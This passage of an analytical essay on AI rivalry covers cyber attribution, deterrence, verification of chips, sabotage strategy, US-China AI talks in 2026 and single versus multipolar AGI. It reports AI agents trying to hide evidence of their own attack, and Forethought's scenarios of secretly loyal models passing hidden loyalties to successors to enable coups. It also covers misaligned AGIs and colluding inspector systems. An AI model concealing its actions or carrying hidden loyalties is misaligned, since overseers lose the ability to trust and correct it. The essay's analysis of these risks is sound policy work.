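One aggressive party can also protect the others from suspicion. With two suspects, if C attacks six times as often as B, the probability that B is guilty falls from 80 to 40 per cent. B can then attack with less fear of punishment, and as B attacks more, C becomes a less obvious suspect. Baliga and colleagues therefore argue that a government cannot deter its main rivals one at a time while ignoring everyone else.

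According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea look responsible. In 1998, American investigators first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Sometimes nobody retaliates because it is unclear who attacked. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives this as the reason the United States did not retaliate after Titan Rain, a breach in the early 2000s in which hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software.

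Better investigation would usually help, but not always. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to trace can weaken it, as can insisting on too much certainty. Even perfect attribution would do little to deter someone who does not mind being punished, such as the few people in Bostrom's account who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves.

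### What access adds to an attacker

Access to a strong model matters only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than they already could. The hacking tests and the Hugging Face break-in described earlier show that the models are skilled at cyber operations. But access to the best model does not always add much, since Anthropic says even its small Haiku model could reproduce the exploit behind the June order. This evidence does not show how many more attacks succeed because of AI.

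Defenders have benefited too. Project Glasswing helped its partners repair their software, and wide access to a Chinese model helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in. These examples do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

The best evidence for biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

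The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI access did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced or greatly increased the chance of success.

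Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

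The models were weakest at choosing genetic material for the molecular cloning task, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. During the study, participants with AI access came to think AI was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot from mid-2025 could quickly turn most novices into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence about today's stronger models, trained scientists, teams, or people with more than eight weeks. The five successes without AI also show that some novices can complete such work with ordinary online resources. Even a modest benefit from AI could matter if enough people tried. If fifty groups each had a 1 per cent chance of success, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would raise the probability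 that at least one succeeded from 39.5 to 50.6 per cent.

### Whether new holders become cautious

All these calculations would be too pessimistic if having a dangerous technology made its holders more careful. Political scientists have argued about whether nuclear weapons have this effect. Waltz thought that having several great powers made miscalculation more likely, but he also believed that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war rarer. He and Scott Sagan set out opposing views in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

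Waltz argues that a state needs only a few nuclear weapons that can survive an attack to threaten its enemy with unbearable losses. Leaders don't have to be wise or kind to understand this, so he expects new nuclear states to behave as cautiously as the old ones. Sagan replies that the large organisations controlling the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and make mistakes. Military leaders may favour preventive war, leave weapons open to attack, or fail to prevent accidents. For example, the United States for a time kept nuclear bombers continuously in the air so that an enemy could not destroy them all on the ground, but this raised the risk of accidental or unauthorised attacks.

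The record gives each of them some support. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. This counts against Waltz, since the weapons did not prevent the war, but the fact that it remained limited counts in his favour.

The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The nine nuclear states have had these weapons for roughly 500 country-years. If each state had an independent 0.6 per cent chance per year of using one, the chance of no use in all that time would still be about 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the nine would use a nuclear weapon in any given year would also be about 5 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a risk of that size.

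Waltz's argument applies less well to AI. It depends on an attacker expecting its victim to identify it and strike back, but identifying the attacker becomes harder as the number of suspects grows. It also depends on holders agreeing about how bad the outcome would be. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison cite differences such as disagreement about AI's risks, its wide civilian use, and its fast, uncertain development. A nuclear explosion in a city is obvious to everyone, but a company can use a dangerous AI system every day for ordinary work without recognising the danger.

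Nuclear weapons also require material that is difficult and expensive to produce, which has helped keep the number of nuclear states low and, as far as anyone knows, keep the weapons away from private groups. Anyone with enough storage can copy a published model. Waltz's reasoning could still apply to a few states with AI projects that their rivals can find and attack. It gives much less reason to expect caution from a small group with a downloaded model, especially if the group has no territory to defend and thinks nobody will trace an attack back to it.

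## Deterrence and agreements between rivals

Two rivals can keep a bargain that nobody enforces if they expect to go on dealing with each other and each would notice if the other cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, both holders defect because they choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating as soon as the other does.

### When a bargain enforces itself

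As before, each party gets 3 per round if both hold back an unsafe system and 1 if both rush it out. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other rush, and then rushes in every later round. Let δ be the weight a party puts on a payoff one round away, so that at δ = 0.8 it counts 80 per cent as much as the same payoff now.

Holding back in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a party gives each round relative to the one before. Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more.

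If a cheater goes unnoticed and collects the payoff of 5 for *n* rounds before its rival reacts, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds of undetected cheating | Lowest weight on the next round that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In every row, the bargain holds only if payoffs still count at least half as much when the rival reacts as they did when the cheating began. Ordinary impatience is unlikely to break that condition, since few governments value next year less than half as much as this one. But the weight on later payoffs also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a decisive victory is more likely than not to end the race before anyone discovers the cheating, the bargain fails even between perfectly patient governments. The value of victory makes cheating even more tempting. People who expect a winner-take-all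 finish therefore have good reason to doubt that repetition will stop AI rivals from cheating.

Under permanent retaliation, a single false report of cheating also ends the agreement. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 5 per cent of years, the agreement has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A milder rule can work, with punishment limited to two rounds. A cheater gains 2 in the round when it cheats and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62 and detection is immediate. Neither rule guarantees cooperation, because both parties rushing in every round is also an equilibrium.

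More parties make full compliance less likely. If each party complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 81 per cent with two parties, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten. For ten parties to have a 90 per cent chance of full compliance, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99. Real parties do not decide independently, since a government that sees others complying has more reason to comply itself.

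A single breach does more damage to some agreements than to others. A deal to slow the largest training runs could survive cheating by a party that is years behind, but a ban on publishing a dangerous model fails the first time anyone breaks it. Punishment is also harder to target when an agreement has many parties. If ten parties agree to slow down and one goes back to racing because another cheated, it also endangers the eight that kept their word. A large agreement therefore needs penalties that fall mainly on the cheater, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

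### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to verify. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips and the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and use tamper-evident cameras to check between visits. Satellites could find large undeclared data centres.

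A computer at a known place could also help to prove where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is precise enough to show which country a chip is in. It is for most countries, though 100 kilometres would not separate Singapore from southern Malaysia. They also suggest chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. China would be very unlikely to accept an American authority, since Washington could then switch off Chinese data centres.

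Inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a stronger model the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see code and records that the owner wants to keep secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could examine these on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreement, though they call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, which would be difficult when tests of AI systems are unreliable and OpenAI's agents tried to hide the evidence of their own attack.

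Inspectors would also miss better algorithms. They can confirm that a state has destroyed a missile, but they could not prove that a model no longer exists, because the state may have copied the file before deleting it. Stolen and downloaded models would be just as hard to find because they run on ordinary rented hardware.

Inspection can deter cheating even if it might miss some violations. If inspectors have a chance *d* of noticing a violation in each round, and retaliation is permanent, cooperation can last when δ, the weight the parties give to future rounds, is at least 1/(1 + *d*). A 50 per cent chance of detection requires a δ of 0.67, and a 10 per cent chance requires 0.91. An agreement that limits very large training runs could plausibly reach the 50 per cent rate, because such runs need many chips for a long time. A promise not to develop better hacking tools seems unlikely to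 reach it.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that governments would keep a promise to pause AI development at a danger threshold. Armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose relying instead on the fear of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They believe the major powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

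The threat works only if rivals can find the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is fairly easy, because a spy could get into most AI companies with only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging program.

The rivals must then decide that the project has crossed a red line. The three authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would take a year. They also write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This makes the red line much vaguer, since it depends on what a frightened rival believes.

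Sabotage could start with small steps. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than its owners expected. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then the building itself. Putting the computers underground would offer limited protection. Construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could interfere before it was finished.

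To keep a cyberattack from turning into a war, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each side remained vulnerable.

Deterrence proposals include threats against targets unrelated to AI because these make an attempt to win less worthwhile. Suppose a state values winning at 100 units and would spend 20 on the attempt. If a rival can stop the project but do nothing else, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped is below 80 per cent. If the rival would also do 50 units of damage elsewhere when it stopped the project, that threshold falls to about 53 per cent. But a rival that threatens this much damage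 also has more to fear from retaliation, so its threat is harder to believe.

### Criticisms of the sabotage strategy

Arnold (2025) made the best-known objection to deterrence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Rivals that watch chips and buildings may miss an advance that comes from better methods, or they may attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja defended deterrence against this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Deterrence does not need perfect observation, since a state may hold back if it will probably be caught. This answers the worry about missed projects better than the worry about mistaken attacks, because a rival that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones.

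Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help a saboteur to stay hidden. But a state that mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't learn that continuing is risky, and it may also blame a rival for a real bug. Their partial answer is that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, even if individual attacks are not. A state could then warn its rivals in general terms while hiding what it had done. But a rival with a disappointing model would still have no way of knowing whether it had been sabotaged for ignoring the warning.

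Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The authors compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching. An AI company can keep copies of its model and code in several places, so a saboteur might have to find a new way in every few months. Causing only a delay is less of a problem if the aim is to gain time. The authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

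The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it would attack first, to stop a project that has not yet hurt anyone and that may also run hospital software. This looks more like the preventive attacks that Mueller considered the most likely route from an AI race to war. The party that is behind may welcome an exchange of sabotage that the leader would find ruinous, as in his comparison with trading a rook for a queen.

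MAIM's deterrent effect depends largely on whether AI could give one state control over the others. If Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, such a power would have little reason to risk a war by bombing a rival's data centre. The threat of such an attack would then deter few projects, though it would also be less necessary. MAIM seems most convincing as a reason for a government not to announce a crash programme for superintelligence. To keep the peace, it would require frightened governments to interpret ambiguous evidence correctly and to stop escalating at the agreed step.

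### Sabotage with more than two parties

Two parties that deter each other make two threats, one in each direction. With N parties, the number of threats is N(N − 1), because each party must deter all the others. Every threat needs its own clear warning and believable response.

When there are more parties, each also has an incentive to let another stop a bid for dominance. Suppose one party makes a real bid, stopping it is worth 10 to each rival, a single attack is enough, and the attacker loses 3 through retaliation. A lone rival would attack, but two or more would each prefer that another did it. If all the rivals behave alike, there is an equilibrium in which each waits just often enough that the others are indifferent between attacking and waiting. With *m* rivals, the chance that nobody attacks is then 0.3 raised to the power *m*/(*m* − 1).

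Now suppose the project is harmless, but each rival has an independent 5 per cent chance of judging it dangerous and attacking. The table gives the chances of both errors.

| Parties | Threats | Nobody stops a real bid | Somebody attacks a harmless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 19% |
| 10 | 90 | 26% | 37% |

Failures to act and failures to hold back both become more common as more parties join. The numbers are invented, and rivals that shared evidence and costs could make fewer of both errors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together, but these would require the kind of agreement their strategy was meant to do without.

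The victim also has to work out who attacked it, which gets harder with every extra suspect. Sabotage of AI training would be especially hard to trace, because the victim must first rule out an accident. A third party could damage A's data centre, leave traces that point to B, and gain ground while A and B fight. Even if rivals have agreed on a list of escalation steps, the list is of little use to a government that cannot tell who took the last step.

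### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have chosen talks over formal inspections or an open policy of sabotage. According to the Los Angeles Times, they held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023, and Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel. At the next talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two countries still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

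Americans are suspicious too. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that people in Washington find it hard to believe China is concentrating on practical applications. They wonder whether this is a cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Counting chips could ease that fear, because such a programme would need many of them.

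The release of Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel. Officials discussed it before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and afterwards China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The dialogue does not seem to have been a priority for the White House. Tekin's summary of the American list of results, in *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China* (2026), covers items from Boeing aircraft to poultry imports but does not mention AI.

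At their September summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. Both governments announced the plans on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Trump did not present these measures as limits on development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

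An incident channel does not require either side to slow down, which probably explains why they could agree on it, but each government must know what its own companies' systems are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home. They would also need technical staff and a shared threshold for warning the other side. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

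In the invented blackout, such a channel would let A ask B what happened before putting its forces on alert. A would learn little from a bare denial, but records of what B's systems had done that night would be more convincing if A could check them. The channel would help less if company C were responsible, unless a government using the channel could make C open its records. It would work best if the blackout really were an accident, because the government responsible would want to be believed and have little to hide.

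### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said the two countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences. He described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The United States issued its new rule on rented chips six days later.

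Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it.

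The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He considered this understanding a major achievement and did not expect competition over AI to affect it, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

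VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

Bessent's wording leaves it unclear whether a machine could decide alone to shoot down a drone approaching a ship, which is a military decision but hardly a major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because an outsider can see a missile launch, but not whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved a machine's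 recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if nobody defines which decisions must remain human.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin.

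| Subject | Announced by both governments | Reported by one side | Signs of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreement to create it | Bessent says it is for alerts about serious incidents | No reported use |
| AI dialogue | Agreement to hold it, with a round due in November | Bessent expected exchanges on testing models | Preparatory meetings, but no published results |
| Humans in military decisions | No written commitment | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | No published rules or monitoring |
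| Joint guardrails | No joint text | Trump's announcement | No details |

The United States and China can put an agreement into practice when they want to. The Board of Trade, which they agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trade talks have the advantage that each side can count what the other buys.

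A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They will also need time for tariffs and the expiring trade truce, which will leave less for AI. The other members may have little say. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had removed much of the substance from the G20's agenda. Two governments can negotiate faster than a larger group, and if Fuest's estimates are right, these two control about 90 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure. A deal between them could cover most of the largest training runs, but it would not bind a third country that runs a stolen model.

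Adding even one more power to an agreement is difficult. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time on the same trip, and according to KJZZ they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Nuclear weapons are much easier to count than AI systems, and the three countries have had decades to think about them.

### Agreements among companies

AI companies have also proposed slowing down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI,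 while Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". However, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied the industry did not need a general slowdown.

Altman's promise is an encouraging example of one company matching another's precaution, but it concerns only inspection. Agreeing to let evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to stop work on a profitable model, and none of these companies has made a binding promise about the pace of development. In the United States, competitors that agree to delay their products may also break antitrust law unless the government allows the agreement.

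A slowdown among the American leaders would also leave out the Chinese developers close behind them. If those developers were six months behind and continued at full speed while the leaders went half as fast, they would catch up in a year. It might take longer, because a developer that learns by copying the leaders would have less to copy. The risk still gives the leaders a reason to keep any joint slowdown short, or to insist that China take part. The training pauses of 2026 avoided the problem because they lasted only weeks.

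On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) explains that it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

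The accord asks each company to supervise itself, so it does little to solve the race problem. It does not set a common pace, and a company that breaks its promise faces no agreed penalty from the others. An external auditor could help rivals learn of a violation sooner, but only if the auditor reports it outside the company. The six signatories include Meta, which had shown little enthusiasm for a general slowdown, and Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use. They do not include any Chinese developer, any government's own military programme, or the many groups that run downloaded models.

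No agreement can reach all those groups, but one could affect what they are able to download next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, based on the treaty against biological weapons. Violations would be unusually easy to detect, because the weights would be public and others would notice within hours. But punishing the publisher would not remove any copies, so the penalty would have to be severe enough to deter publication in the first place.

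## Whether fewer holders would be safer

If rivalry among many holders of highly capable AI is dangerous, an obvious remedy is to have fewer holders, or only one. That could mean keeping a dangerous model away from thousands of small groups, or merging the few leading developers into a single project. People often use the same arguments for both, but the case for keeping dangerous models away from small groups is much stronger.

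### What a sole holder could do

A sole holder has no rival to misread or race against. In Armstrong's model of competing teams, a team without competitors could take every precaution and still finish first. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even a short monopoly would help during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI very quickly. The monopolist could slow down when the danger was greatest, and being able to pause for even a few months might be extremely valuable. It could also hold back military uses, ban the most dangerous ones, and guard the model weights more easily.

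Fewer holders also means fewer chances of misuse. If each holder had an independent 0.01 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, going from 10,000 holders to five would cut the yearly risk from 63 to 0.05 per cent, while going from five to one would cut it only to 0.01 per cent. Misuse by small groups is therefore a weak reason to go from five holders to one.

Racing is a better reason to want fewer holders, because even two careful competitors can push each other into cutting corners. But a merger within one country or alliance leaves the foreign competitors in place. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps only a little, because regulators could also restrain the companies if they stayed separate. Competition also has some good effects, such as companies looking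 for faults in one another's systems. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own chips.

The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them, but it would also be a more valuable target. The most likely result is that thieves with few resources would find the weights harder to steal, while China would try harder and might still succeed. Forethought considers it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

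### How a small group could seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and if enough of them refuse to cooperate, the regime falls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems that obey one person. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some robots obey.

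A system could also be secretly loyal to somebody. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation then does the same to its successor. Years later the army buys military systems designed by these models. Its inspectors test the finished product carefully, but they may miss the loyalty because it was introduced generations earlier.

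Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Forethought accepts that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that building it in takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The danger would grow once AI systems did that work and few people were watching.

People plotting a coup might not need AI in the army or the civil service if they alone had access to the strongest systems. They could use these systems to hack military robots, or to design weapons and build them in secret. They would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also help them hide an AI system's secret loyalty to them, because outside auditors would have only weaker AI to search for it.

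Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. More projects also put more people in a position to attempt one. Suppose a sole project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a coup. With five rival projects, the total risk would be 4.9 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance, but 14.1 per cent if each had a 3 per cent chance. It would match the sole project's risk at about 2.1 per cent each. Separate projects therefore help only if their rivalry makes each would-be plotter much less likely to succeed. That seems plausible where the projects are about equally capable and watch one another, but much less so where one is far ahead.

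The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and political strategy, and most of the scenarios also require armies to adopt it widely. It is therefore a forecast, with little direct evidence so far. But if it is right, the harm could be very hard to undo, because rulers who no longer needed human supporters could stay in power indefinitely. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

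### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A sole holder could also do lasting damage while meaning well. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that central control could permanently fix values that much of the world rejects. Large institutions tend to drift from their purpose and stifle new ideas, and an organisation with supreme power would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it. With several holders, each can avoid policies it has seen fail elsewhere, a comparison that a sole holder would lack.

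Mistakes would be especially harmful if the AI systems themselves end up in charge. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of having values that match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good result. If a large number coexist, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also bargain with some of the rest, much as small states gain influence by joining alliances.

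This assumes that the systems succeed or fail separately. If ten developers used the same flawed training method, all ten systems might turn out badly. Even if the outcomes were independent, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten was friendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AGIs. They still lean towards several AGIs as the safer outcome, but enough conflict could reverse that judgement.

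### Using rivals' systems as inspectors

Rivals have a strong motive to find each other's faults. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put less effort into searching its AI for deception than a field of companies, researchers and users would. The public has repeatedly found problems in released models that the developers' testers missed. Since people may soon be unable to keep up with the flaws, the post suggests paying rewards for those that AI systems find in other AI systems.

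Such checks work best if the inspecting system is unrelated to the one it inspects, because systems with shared flaws, like the two warning systems in the earlier example, tend to make the same mistakes. Copies of one model share nearly all their weaknesses, so a sole developer would gain little by having one copy of its model inspect another.

Unrelated systems could still collude, as some pricing programs seem to have done, or the inspecting system could be too weak. A company may also refuse to give a competitor's AI access to its code. An independent auditor using several companies' models could reduce that problem, provided the models were nearly as capable as the one being inspected. This is a reason to want several developers near the frontier, even though a close race also tempts them to cut corners.

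A single project could copy some of these checks by dividing its own work. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each part of a system access only to what it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one part can't easily reach the rest. A project could limit its staff and AI systems in a similar way, or let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought objects that such checks would only be policy. The project could drop them once it was powerful enough, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors by changing its own rules.

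### Preparing for wider access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than on reducing misuse by restricting access. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become harsher every year to keep working. They would also leave many users dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all those users, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

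*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the same two writers and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the point. For years, automatic tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download them, but they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. The paper admits that the early internet was painful, with teenagers able to bring down major shopping sites. Against biological attacks, it suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which work whether or not an attacker used AI.

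Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They accept that limited releases such as Project Glasswing may help in the short run, so they disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about where the effort should go. They worry that keeping models from bad actors will take money and attention away from repairing weak systems, a concern also raised in the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A delay of a few months does little good for a hospital that has no money for repairs during that time.

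Governments neglect resilience partly because it is harder to organise than restrictions. A president can restrict a company with one order, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires funding from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies. Resilience is also weakest where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A bank can recover from a break-in, but screening DNA orders has to work nearly every time if one missed order could lead to a pandemic.

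Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on AI remaining a tool that people can control. They concede that some measures they favour, such as open models and more competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but an open release cannot be reversed, so changing course would affect only later models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, agrees that defences should not fall behind, but concludes that the United States and its allies must keep control of where the technology goes.

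### What decides between one AGI and several

Governments may not get to choose how many powerful systems there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what happens when the first two AGIs pursue goals of their own. In the simplest version, the leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable the other, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it is able to. A single AGI remains if

attack time < defence time + lag,

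where the lag is how far the follower is behind. The time an AGI needs to become powerful makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

If the leader needs 30 days to attack and the follower needs 3 days to defend itself, the leader wins only if it is more than 27 days ahead. Nobody would know these times exactly, so the model can also treat them as random. The first two rows below are examples from *The Polarity Problem*, with the time unit taken to be days. The other rows repeat the second with only the lag changed.

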